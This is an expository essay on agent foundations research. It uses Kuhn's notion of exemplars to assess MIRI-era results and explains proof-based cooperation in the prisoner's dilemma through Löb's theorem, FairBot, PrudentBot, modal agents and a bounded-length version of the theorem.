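# Logical induction, reflective oracles, proof-based cooperation and quantilization as exemplars for agent foundations research

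## What it takes for a result to serve as an exemplar

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment research that seeks exact mathematical accounts of reasoning, decisions and goals. Researchers study idealized agents, often with unlimited computing power, and hope their accounts will lay the groundwork for making advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Between 2013 and 2016, researchers at or around MIRI produced the field's four best-known results: a proof that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, reflective oracles, quantilizers, and logical induction.

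Theorems alone are a poor guide to what a young field has achieved, since a theorem can be correct and widely admired and still lead to no further progress. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn offered a more demanding standard. He held that sciences grow out of particular solved problems from which people learn to solve others, and he called such a solution an exemplar.

### Kuhn's account

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn defined "normal science" as research that builds on past achievements which a community accepts, for a time, as its foundation. He called these achievements paradigms. They are new enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. The word comes from grammar, where a student conjugates *laudo* by copying the pattern of *amo, amas, amat*. Scientists rarely copy a paradigm in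 that way, and Kuhn preferred a comparison with the common law, in which judges work out what an accepted decision implies under new conditions.

The word "paradigm" soon came to cover far more than model solutions. Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic reader, counted at least twenty-two uses of it in the book, and in a 1969 postscript Kuhn split the concept in two. He called everything that a community of specialists shares its disciplinary matrix, which includes equations such as *f = ma*, favoured models (gas molecules as tiny billiard balls), values such as accuracy and consistency, and exemplars. An exemplar is a concrete solved problem that a student meets in a textbook or laboratory, or that a researcher later meets in a journal. Kindi recounts in *Kuhn's Paradigms* that Kuhn came to regret having let one word spread from the model solutions to "the whole bloody tradition".

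Kuhn thought exemplars teach students things that laws alone cannot. Physics students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but could not do the problems at the end of it. Kuhn's explanation is that *f = ma* is only the sketch of a law. For a body in free fall it becomes *mg = m d²s/dt²*; for a simple pendulum it becomes *mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt²*; for two coupled oscillators it becomes a pair of equations. A student cannot tell from the general formula which version to write down, and learns this by coming to see a new problem as like one already solved.

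His best historical case spans three generations. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one incline gains just enough speed to climb to its starting height on a second incline, whatever the slope, and he learned to see a pendulum with all its weight at one point in the same way. Christiaan Huygens then studied the swing of an extended body, such as a metal bar. He imagined the bar as many of Galileo's point-pendulums bound together, with the bonds released in mid-swing. Each point would rise to a different height, but their common centre of gravity would rise only as far as it had fallen. Daniel Bernoulli applied the same picture to water flowing out of a hole in a tank. As a little water escapes, the centre of gravity of all the water sinks slightly. If every particle then flew upward as far as its speed allowed, the centre of gravity would regain the height it had lost. In a wide tank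 with water standing at height *h* above the hole, the escape of a small mass *m* lowers the centre of gravity as much as if that mass had fallen a distance *h*. Leaving at speed *v*, the mass could climb to *v²/2g*. Equating the two heights gives *v = √(2gh)*, the long-sought speed of the outflow.

All three men relied on the principle that actual descent equals potential ascent. Kuhn remarks that this sentence is almost useless to someone who has not worked the problems, because they would not know what counts as a descent or an ascent in a tank of water. Bernoulli learned how to identify them from Huygens's solution.

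Kuhn described the problems of normal science as puzzles. Like a jigsaw, each has a solution, and rules limit what counts as one. Mixing pieces from two different jigsaws makes a task that no longer tests skill. When someone fails to solve a real puzzle, colleagues blame the solver and keep the method. For example, eighteenth-century scientists repeatedly failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws. Some proposed changing the law of gravitation at short distances, but others kept it, and in 1750 one of them worked out how to apply it correctly.

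Kuhn observed that a paradigm can cut a community off from important problems that cannot be stated using its concepts. He also observed that pressing problems, such as a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, are often not puzzles, since they may have no solution. Aligning machines more intelligent than their makers looks like a problem of this sort. Nobody can promise that it has a solution, and people disagree about what would count as one. Agent foundations can be read as an attempt to turn parts of it into puzzles.

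### MIRI's agenda and its method

MIRI announced its plan for this work on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. In the plan, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes. They divided the work into six topics. Four concerned reliable reasoning: models of a world that contains the agent, decision theory, uncertainty about logical facts, and reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. The other two were tolerance of human error and the learning of values. They later reissued the text as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, and the field is now known as agent foundations. The text became a book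 chapter in 2017.

In a post for MIRI's summer fundraiser, Soares explained how the institute chose its problems. Researchers asked what they would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler. His example is a computer the size of Jupiter whose only task is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. That much computing power makes some tasks easy in principle. Suppose an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A program could treat every possible program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that conflict with its observations, weight the rest by simplicity, and give the answers they predict will score best. This is roughly a bounded version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that plans with a mixture over all computable environments. The method fails on the diamond task because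 each hypothesis is a black box. The program can read off the score a hypothesis predicts, but it has no way to find the carbon atoms inside the hypothesis. Soares concluded that researchers were missing something besides computing power, and MIRI restricted itself to problems that nobody knew how to solve even by brute force. From these it picked the ones on which mathematicians could make progress immediately, which ordinary AI research would probably neglect, and which people could not safely leave to a machine.

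The case for working this way relies on an analogy with computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the last. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible continuations. No computer could carry out the full search, and forty-six years passed before Deep Blue beat the world champion, but practical programs were built on the concepts of game trees and backtracking. Soares and Fallenstein grant that in many fields the application came before the theory, but they reply that the theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people. The claim Soares himself singled out as controversial is that problems found in this way will matter whatever design future AI systems have.

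The agenda also inherited an exemplar, a prediction problem that Ray Solomonoff posed in 1964. In it, an agent sees one bit at a time and must guess the next. Solomonoff admitted any computable process as a possible world, favoured simple worlds over complex ones, and scored the agent by its predictions. In 2000 Hutter let the agent act as well as predict, and replaced the score with a reward. Shane Legg and Hutter turned the result into a general measure of intelligence in 2007. Soares and Fallenstein then asked for the counterpart of Solomonoff's problem when the agent is part of the world it predicts. This sequence closely resembles the line from Galileo to Bernoulli, except that its last step was still an unanswered question.

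### The four results

The earliest of MIRI's own candidates, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, predates the agenda. Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire and Eliezer Yudkowsky circulated a draft in 2013 and posted a preprint in 2014. It describes programs that cooperate once they can prove that their opponent will, and Soares and Fallenstein cited it as recent progress in decision theory. In 2015, Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano presented reflective oracles, which let idealized agents reason about equally powerful agents, at LORI, a conference on logic and rationality. In 2016, Taylor introduced quantilizers, agents that choose among fairly good actions rather than insisting on the best, at a workshop of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. That September, Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew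 Critch, Soares and Taylor posted *Logical Induction*, which presents a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A short version appeared in 2017 at TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge.

The circle was small. Taylor had a hand in three of the four results, and Christiano and Fallenstein in two each.

### Four tests

An exemplar is easy to confuse with a famous result, a useful tool or a research agenda. People may cite a famous result for the question it raised, or as proof that a field exists, without learning a method from it. A useful tool serves people who have no interest in the research that produced it. Kuhn's example is the theory of matter, which many groups of specialists used until about 1920 but none had as its own subject. A research agenda lists problems that are still open, whereas Kuhn's students learn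 from problems that someone has already solved. For example, on its page for *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI offered the open problems in its papers as a guide for newcomers to alignment.

Four questions help to tell these things apart. One is whether the result poses further puzzles that people can solve. By 1969 Kuhn thought that even immature schools share examples of a sort, but that the examples of a mature science identify challenging puzzles, supply clues to their solutions and all but guarantee that a clever solver will succeed. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, for example, follows its account of proof-based cooperation with an open problem about how long certain proofs must be, and suggests a small computation to start with. A mathematician would know what an answer to that problem looks like and how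 to begin, but would know neither if asked only how real AI systems might come to trust one another.

It also matters whether later authors reuse the technique or only take up the problem. Bernoulli solved a problem about water with the trick Huygens had used on pendulums, which was to release the parts and follow the centre of gravity. Someone who reads about proof-based cooperation and then designs programs that cooperate by simulating each other has taken up the problem without reusing the technique. An extension here means work that proves, builds or tests something new with the original definitions or techniques, so a passing citation doesn't count.

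The achievements Kuhn described draw people away from other approaches, so if only the people who produced a result extend it, their work may show little more than their own persistence or their employer's. An outside author is someone who was not employed by MIRI and did not help write the original paper. Grants and mentoring can still tie outside authors to MIRI, and those ties need separate mention. A small research community is not a problem in itself, since Kuhn put the typical specialist community at perhaps a hundred people and thought that some had fewer than twenty-five.

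The last test is whether later results build on one another, as Bernoulli's work depended on Huygens's, which depended on Galileo's. Ten papers that each extend the same theorem by one step, without building on each other, can be a sign that the theorem is useful, but they don't form a tradition.

Published papers are imperfect evidence of whether a result serves as an exemplar. Kuhn believed that much of what an exemplar teaches is tacit and passes from person to person in training, so citations don't record it. A larger difficulty is that he drew his cases mostly from sciences in which measurements can contradict a theory. Newton's followers, for example, could check their calculations against the moon's observed motion. But a mathematician can solve well-posed puzzles about idealized agents for years without any of the solutions applying to a real agent. A result could therefore pass every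 test for an exemplar and start a working line of research without contributing anything to AI alignment.

### Computability, oracles and Peano arithmetic

Most of what follows uses terms from logic and the theory of computation. A function is computable if some program, given any input, eventually stops with the correct value. Many well-defined functions are not computable. The standard example is the halting function, which gives whether a program ever stops. Suppose a program H could compute this for every program. One could then write a program that runs H on its own code, loops forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will loop forever. H is wrong about this program, so no such H exists.

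Limit-computable functions form a wider class. A function is limit-computable if some program can produce an endless series of guesses that changes only finitely often and settles on the right value, even if the program never indicates that it has settled. Halting is limit-computable because a program can simulate another program, guess "never stops" while it runs, and permanently switch the guess if it stops. If the value is a real number, such as a probability, the guesses need only converge to it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted initial probabilities for logical sentences that a program could approximate in this way, so that a limited reasoner could start from rough values and improve them. In 2013, Hutter and colleagues defined a desirable set of probabilities for logical sentences, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved the same year that no program can approximate it, even in the limit.

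An oracle is an imaginary device that answers every question of some fixed kind in one step, including questions that no program could settle. A machine with an oracle for halting can decide which ordinary programs stop. It cannot decide this for machines that have the same oracle, because such a machine could check whether it will halt and then do the opposite. A stronger oracle would handle those machines but fail on machines that use it. AIXI has the same problem. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that AIXI plans over computable environments but is itself uncomputable. So the worlds it considers don't include any that contain a second AIXI.

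Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication, and induction. Under induction, a property holds for every number if it holds for zero and always carries over from one number to the next. A proof in PA is a finite text that a computer can check. Because numbers can encode programs and proofs, sentences of PA can describe both. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an elaborate machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes, where some sentence of arithmetic is true exactly when the ball lands in the top chute.

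Some of these sentences concern proof itself. Logicians write □φ for the arithmetical sentence which states that some number encodes a PA proof of φ. As Levine stresses, □φ is a sentence that can appear in PA's own proofs, whereas "PA proves φ", written PA ⊢ φ, is a statement about PA made from outside it. A computer can search through all proofs in order, and the search will find a proof of φ if one exists and run forever otherwise. Provability is therefore limit-computable but not computable, like halting.

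Kurt Gödel proved that if PA is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute some sentences, and it cannot prove its own consistency. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that an artificial agent that trusts only what it can prove in such a system therefore cannot establish that a successor using the same system is consistent.

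## Cooperation by proof in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) gives each player a payoff of 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is a point better in both cases, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperation. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome where neither player can gain by switching alone. But both players get less from it than from mutual cooperation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*,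 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied a game of this kind in early 1950. They had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row to see whether people would learn to settle on the equilibrium.

In 1966 Anatol Rapoport discussed an argument for cooperating even in a single game. The argument is that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, so the only possible results are 2 each or 1 each, and both players should prefer 2. Howard found the argument unusual, and he replaced the players with computer programs so that he could examine it without getting into free will and backwards causation.

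### Programs that recognize their copies

The economist Ken Binmore had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode their programs) written on their foreheads. Howard turned this into an imaginary tournament in which every program receives its opponent's source code before it chooses. The obvious strategy is to simulate the opponent, but if both programs do this, each simulation contains another and neither program ever finishes. Howard noticed that this problem disappears if one program runs on a much faster computer. The fast program can simulate the slow one and copy its move. The slow program then does best by cooperating, but this solution doesn't work for two equally fast programs.

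Howard proposed MIRROR, a program that cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. MIRROR needs access to its own text, which it can get through a trick called quining. Howard's English version is a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions are to check whether another text consists of the quoted words followed by the same words in quotation marks, a test that only the algorithm itself passes. An appendix gives a version in BASIC.

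If five MIRRORs and five unconditional defectors all play each other once, each MIRROR scores 13 points and each defector scores 9. The dominance argument fails here because it compares the two moves with the opponent's move held fixed. In a program game, where each player submits a program that can read the other's, a player who replaces MIRROR with an unconditional defector also changes what the opponent does.

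Preston McAfee had independently found the same solution in an unpublished 1984 paper, which Howard learned of just before his own went to press. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) gave the idea its standard form. A program equilibrium is a choice of one program per player such that no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. Two MIRRORs are a program equilibrium, since a player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1.

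Tennenholtz also proved that program games have many equilibria. The highest payoff a player can guarantee when everyone else tries to minimize it is 1 in Howard's game. Any payoffs that the players can reach by acting independently, possibly at random, and that give each player at least this guaranteed amount are the payoffs of some program equilibrium. The players can achieve this by all submitting the same text, which contains the agreed strategies and a punishment for each player. Each program compares the other texts with its own and punishes anyone whose text differs. For example, one player could always cooperate while the other cooperates half the time. The first then averages 1 point and the second 2.5, and neither can gain by submitting a different program.

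Later papers call MIRROR "CliqueBot" because it cooperates only within a clique of its own copies. Howard himself noticed that someone could add a few spaces to the program and get another version that recognizes its own copies, and the two versions would defect against each other. He suggested comparing only the subroutine that plays the prisoner's dilemma. Mikio Nakayama, an economist at Keio University, later defined programs that also recognize similar programs. Checking the other program against a list of acceptable texts would help too, but the programmers would have to foresee every partner.

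Some programs still use simple text comparisons. In the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan recalled a tournament in which many entrants cooperated with any program that contained a particular string declaring cooperation. He doubted that this rule made sense on reflection but thought that such tricks could be better than nothing when a program has little time to analyse its opponent.

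### Löb's theorem

A program that can prove facts about its opponent's behaviour can also base its choice on that behaviour, whatever the opponent's text looks like. This idea developed on the forum LessWrong. In *AI cooperation in practice*, posted in 2010 or earlier, Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it) offered proofs about programs that reason about their own output. He warned that the argument was "probably wrong or incomplete" and hoped others would find the correct answers. Readers checked the proofs, and he reposted them on the forum's wiki.

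The wiki page begins with a puzzle about a program that searches all proofs up to some length for a proof that it returns 1. If it finds one, it returns 1. Otherwise it does the same for 2 and then for 3, and if all three searches fail, it returns 0. Cousin it argued in *AI cooperation in practice* that the program returns 1, although nothing in its code seems to favour that answer over 0.

The explanation is a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let □φ be the arithmetical sentence which states that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves φ. Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. Most people who use PA believe that any sentence it proves is true, but PA can prove □φ → φ only if it also proves φ. As Levine notes, Gödel's theorem about consistency is a special case. If φ is a contradiction, □φ → φ amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so if PA proved this claim, it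 would also prove the contradiction.

The proof of Löb's theorem is short and, like Howard's algorithm, relies on self-reference. For any φ there is a sentence ψ for which PA proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). In words, ψ is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Assume that PA proves □φ → φ.

1. If PA proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → φ, because the two are equivalent.
2. If PA proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, because it can verify any proof that exists.
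3. So if PA proves ψ, it proves φ. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, which gives PA ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
4. Combining this with the assumption gives PA ⊢ □ψ → φ.
5. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so PA ⊢ ψ.
6. Since ψ now has a proof, PA ⊢ □ψ, and step 4 gives PA ⊢ φ.

In Slepnev's puzzle, let φ be "the program returns 1". If a short enough proof of φ exists, the program finds it and returns 1. PA can prove this from the program's code, so a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that the program does return 1. A reader commenting on *AI cooperation in practice* asked whether the same argument could show that it returns 2. It can't, because a proof that the program returns 2 would make it return 2 only if the search for a proof of φ had already failed, and PA can't prove in advance that this search fails.

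### Why two FairBots cooperate

FairBot applies the same idea to the prisoner's dilemma. It searches for a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it, and cooperates if and only if such a proof exists. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Bárász, Christiano and colleagues credit Slepnev with the first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself. They also give a version of the proof for two FairBots with different source code, so the programs don't need to be copies of each other.

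Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

1. The second FairBot cooperates if A has a proof, and PA can verify this from its code. So PA ⊢ □A → B.
2. For the same reason, PA ⊢ □B → A.
3. Together these give PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), where ∧ means "and".
4. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" has a proof of each part, so PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
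5. Steps 3 and 4 give PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
6. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ A ∧ B.

PA therefore contains a proof that both programs cooperate. Each program eventually finds the proof it is looking for, and cooperates.

Each program has to establish what the other does before it can act, but they avoid the regress of Howard's simulators because neither runs the other. FairBot goes through a list of finite texts and checks whether each is a valid proof of a particular sentence. The proof it finds uses only the fact that the opponent cooperates if a proof exists, so it doesn't have to trace the opponent's search step by step. Löb's theorem turns that conditional fact into the unconditional conclusion that the opponent cooperates.

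Two FairBots cooperate because each defects by default and needs a proof that the other cooperates in order to cooperate itself. Without the mathematics, mutual defection also looks consistent, since perhaps neither program finds a proof and both defect. If two programs instead cooperated by default and defected only on finding a proof that the other defects, the same derivation, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", would show that they defect against each other.

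No opponent can exploit FairBot, meaning that no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and if PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, then the opponent does cooperate. Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium. A player who submits some other program can never get the 3 points for defecting against a cooperator, so the best available result is still 2. The same reasoning applies to any unexploitable program that cooperates with itself.

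### Modal agents

In April 2013, six researchers developed this single match into a general theory at a MIRI research workshop in Berkeley. The result was on LessWrong by June, and they later thanked the forum's readers for comments on a draft. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), the version they prepared for a 2014 workshop, lists only Fallenstein and Yudkowsky as MIRI staff. The other four gave their affiliations as Quixey, Nilcons, Google and the University of California at Berkeley.

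The theory covers programs called modal agents. A modal agent chooses its action based on what PA can prove about how its opponent acts towards it and towards a fixed list of simpler modal agents. Its rule is a formula built from statements such as "the opponent cooperates with me", the usual logical connectives, and □. Every statement about an action must be inside a □. For FairBot playing an opponent X, the rule is FairBot(X) = C ↔ □[X(FairBot) = C], where C is cooperation, D is defection, and X(Y) is X's action against Y. CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects, are also modal agents. CliqueBot isn't, because it treats two programs differently even when they provably behave alike.

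These rules belong to provability logic, the branch of modal logic that deals with statements about what can be proved. Earlier attempts to find pairs of actions that fit two programs' rules sometimes found several pairs, or none. Provability logic can guarantee exactly one pair for modal agents because every statement about an action is inside a □. Anyone can therefore calculate the result of a match between two modal agents without searching for proofs. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that does this efficiently.

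One can calculate the outcome of a match by hand using levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, □P counts as true if P is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every statement of the form □P is true there, including "PA proves a contradiction". The actions at any level depend only on the levels below, so one can start at level 0 and work upwards. After finitely many levels the actions stop changing, and these final actions are the ones the two programs actually take. The lowest levels can give different actions because they describe imaginary versions of arithmetic in which PA, or PA with some consistency axioms added, proves a contradiction.

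For example, when FairBot plays DefectBot, it cooperates at level 0 because "PA proves that DefectBot cooperates" counts as true there. FairBot defects at level 1 because DefectBot defected at level 0, and it defects at every level after that. Correspondingly, PA alone cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, since it would first have to rule out a proof of the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1, which is PA with an added axiom stating that PA is consistent, can prove that FairBot defects.

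### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2 points, when it could have defected and gotten 3. Bárász and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent X if PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot. Otherwise it defects. The second condition makes PrudentBot defect against opponents that cooperate with everybody.

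Three matches show how the levels work.

| Level | FairBot's action against DefectBot | PrudentBot's action against CooperateBot | PrudentBot's action against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C |
| 1 | D | C | C |
| 2 | D | D | C |
| 3 and above | D | D | C |

A proof in PA+1 requires a statement to be true at every lower level except level 0. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 1, so it fails PrudentBot's check from level 2 onwards, and PrudentBot defects. FairBot defects against DefectBot from level 1 onwards, so it passes the check at every level. PrudentBot and FairBot then each cooperate if the other has cooperated at all lower levels. Both cooperate at level 0, so they cooperate at every level. PrudentBot cooperates with itself for the same reason. In the paper's proof, both of these matches reduce to the pair of conditionals that Löb's theorem settled for two FairBots.

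The next table gives the settled result of every match. The first letter is the action of the program on the left, the second is its opponent's action, and the number is the left-hand program's payoff.

| Program | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | CC, 2 | CC, 2 | CC, 2 | DD, 1 | 7 |
| PrudentBot | CC, 2 | CC, 2 | DC, 3 | DD, 1 | 8 |
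| CooperateBot | CC, 2 | CD, 0 | CC, 2 | CD, 0 | 4 |
| DefectBot | DD, 1 | DD, 1 | DC, 3 | DD, 1 | 6 |

PrudentBot comes out ahead only because CooperateBot is in the field. Among the other three programs, it does exactly as well as FairBot.

PrudentBot needs the stronger system to check that its opponent defects against DefectBot. If it used PA for both proofs, the check would also cover the opponent's behavior at level 0. FairBot and PrudentBot both cooperate with DefectBot at that level, so both would fail the check, and PrudentBot would defect against FairBot and against its own copies.

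Bárász and colleagues also proved that PrudentBot has to refer to some third program. Suppose a modal agent's choice depends only on how its opponent plays against it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The agent's rule therefore gives the same result for FairBot and CooperateBot, so the agent must cooperate with CooperateBot too.

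Whether a program should defect against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, is disputable. "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" defends doing so with the example of a person with a cold, who can stay at home or go out and infect friends. The virus could mutate into something more dangerous but almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody thinks the patient should cooperate by spreading it. The example supports defecting against things that don't respond to predictions about others. It is less persuasive when the unconditional cooperator is a person or a system whose welfare matters, though the paper replies that someone who cared enough about the virus would have different payoffs and so would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma.

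### Limits of the result

FairBot as described isn't a practical program, because if no proof exists, its search never ends and it never defects. Bárász and colleagues avoid the problem by treating agents as formulas of arithmetic, which can be true or false without anyone computing them. LaVictoire and colleagues give their agents an oracle that answers questions about provability. Both papers point out that FairBot can instead search proofs up to some maximum length, and that two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Later work established how this bounded version behaves, but the computations might still be intractably long.

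The two programs also need proof systems with enough in common. It is enough that both can prove everything that some common system proves, that Löb's theorem applies in the common system, and that the common system can verify this overlap. The programs can use different programming languages and even different axioms. In one example, one FairBot uses PA+1 and the other uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two still cooperate, although their axioms contradict each other.

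But the second of these programs, which has the false axiom, is no longer protected against exploitation. If an opponent cooperates only if PA proves a contradiction, the program can prove that this opponent cooperates, so it cooperates and the opponent defects. LaVictoire and colleagues describe their agents as cooperating without the prior coordination that CliqueBot requires. The programs' texts need no such coordination, but their designers must still choose logical systems that overlap, and those systems must also be sound for the choice to be safe.

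*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) raises a practical objection. Lin and colleagues point out that no general method can verify what arbitrary programs do, and that today's learned strategies are usually neural networks with millions of parameters that other agents cannot interpret. FairBot defects against an opponent it can't analyse, so it stays safe but may miss many chances to cooperate. Lin and colleagues also object that program equilibrium breaks down under trivial changes to a program's text. That is a fair criticism of CliqueBot, but FairBot was designed to avoid this problem.

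The theorem also does not imply that rational players will cooperate. Two DefectBots also form a program equilibrium, and Tennenholtz's theorem allows many others, including some with unequal payoffs. Bárász and colleagues consider whether sufficiently intelligent agents would cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma and answer "no, not yet". They call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of the set-up.

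Researchers hoped to show that PrudentBot, or some other modal agent, is the best choice, but they found several obstacles. One is TrollBot, which cooperates with exactly those programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, and so defects against PrudentBot. More generally, if two modal agents ever act differently against some modal agent, there is a third modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. Another obstacle is the WaitFairBot family of programs, which resemble FairBot but defect at the first few levels whatever the opponent does. When FairBot plays one of them, it switches to defection at level 1, before WaitFairBot has begun to cooperate, and both end up defecting. Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot likewise fails to reach mutual cooperation with some members of the family.

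As teaching material, the result has much of what Kuhn expected of an exemplar. The argument that worked for two FairBots also applies to PrudentBot, but a learner has to see that the same pair of conditionals is present. Matches between modal agents are also puzzles in Kuhn's sense, since each has a definite answer and a known method for finding it. In 2015 LaVictoire wrote an introduction to Löb's theorem for people who wondered why so many MIRI papers cited it. His short answer was that the theorem illustrates the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world. MIRI's *New report* (2015) reproduces this answer.

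The open problems at the end of the 2014 paper are more varied. One is to find a "natural" definition of the best modal agent, and people could disagree about whether a proposed answer is natural. Another is to work out what happens when probabilities replace proofs. Others concern games with several attractive outcomes, where programs like FairBot only turn the game into a bargaining problem, and games with more than two players. Two programs can agree to cooperate, but the paper describes it as much harder to imagine three programs agreeing on how to divide a fixed prize that they all lose unless a majority backs the same division.

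## Who extended proof-based cooperation, and how

The original FairBot can search for proofs forever, so the result that it cooperates applies to idealized machines. Many people expected programs with a limit on proof length to cooperate as well, but Andrew Critch, a research fellow at MIRI, had never seen a satisfactory proof. He was suspicious because, as he wrote in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, some things are hard to write up because they are false. He found a proof himself, released it as a preprint in February 2016 (Critch 2016), and published the final version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*, in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* (Critch 2019).

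### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

The bounded FairBot, later named DupocBot for "defect unless proof of cooperation", checks every text of up to a fixed number *k* of symbols. It cooperates if one of them proves that the opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. DupocBot always reaches a decision, but Löb's original theorem doesn't settle how it plays against its own copy, because the theorem yields a proof of unknown length and DupocBot can't find a proof longer than *k* symbols.

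Let □ₖφ be the arithmetical sentence stating that φ has a proof of at most *k* symbols. Critch's theorem concerns a family of sentences φ[k], one for each number *k*. If the proof system can prove that □ₖφ[k] → φ[k] for every *k* above some starting point, then for every *k* beyond some threshold, φ[k] has a proof of at most *k* symbols. Critch states the theorem more generally, allowing the length limit to be any computable function of *k* that grows fast enough.

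For two DupocBots, let φ[k] be "DupocBot with limit *k* cooperates with its copy". If φ[k] has a proof of at most *k* symbols, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, which makes φ[k] true. The proof system can prove this from the program's code, so the theorem applies, and the two DupocBots cooperate once *k* is large enough.

The proof resembles that of Löb's theorem, except that it also requires keeping track of proof lengths. A proof counts as short if it has at most (log *k*)² symbols, which is far fewer than *k* when *k* is large. For each *k*, there is a sentence ψ[k] that the system proves equivalent to "if ψ[k] has a short proof, then φ[k]".

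1. Suppose ψ[k] has a short proof. A few more lines turn it into a proof of "if ψ[k] has a short proof, then φ[k]".
2. The system can also check the short proof, which gives it a somewhat longer proof that ψ[k] has a short proof.
3. Combining the two gives a proof of φ[k]. Its length is at most some fixed power of log *k*, which is below *k* for large *k*. So if ψ[k] has a short proof, □ₖφ[k] is true.
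4. By assumption, □ₖφ[k] implies φ[k]. So if ψ[k] has a short proof, then φ[k]. This is equivalent to ψ[k] itself.
5. The system proves step 4 once for all large *k*. To apply it to a particular *k*, it only has to write that number in, which takes about log *k* symbols. So ψ[k] does have a short proof when *k* is large.
6. The system can check this proof too, and step 4 then gives φ[k], still within *k* symbols.

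Critch assumed that the proof system can express every computable function, write the number *k* in about log *k* symbols, use abbreviations, and check a proof with another proof whose length is at most proportional to the first proof's length. Steps 2 and 6 need the last property, which Critch did not prove for any particular system. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proved a weaker form of it for a specific system, in which the length of the checking proof can grow as the sixteenth power of the original length. This is enough because the argument only checks proofs that are tiny compared with *k*.

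It leaves open how large *k* must be. Even without constant factors, (log₂ *k*)¹⁶ is greater than *k* for every *k* from 3 to about 3 × 10³². That figure comes from the method of proof, and the real threshold could be far lower. Duclaux and colleagues show that a threshold exists but don't calculate it.

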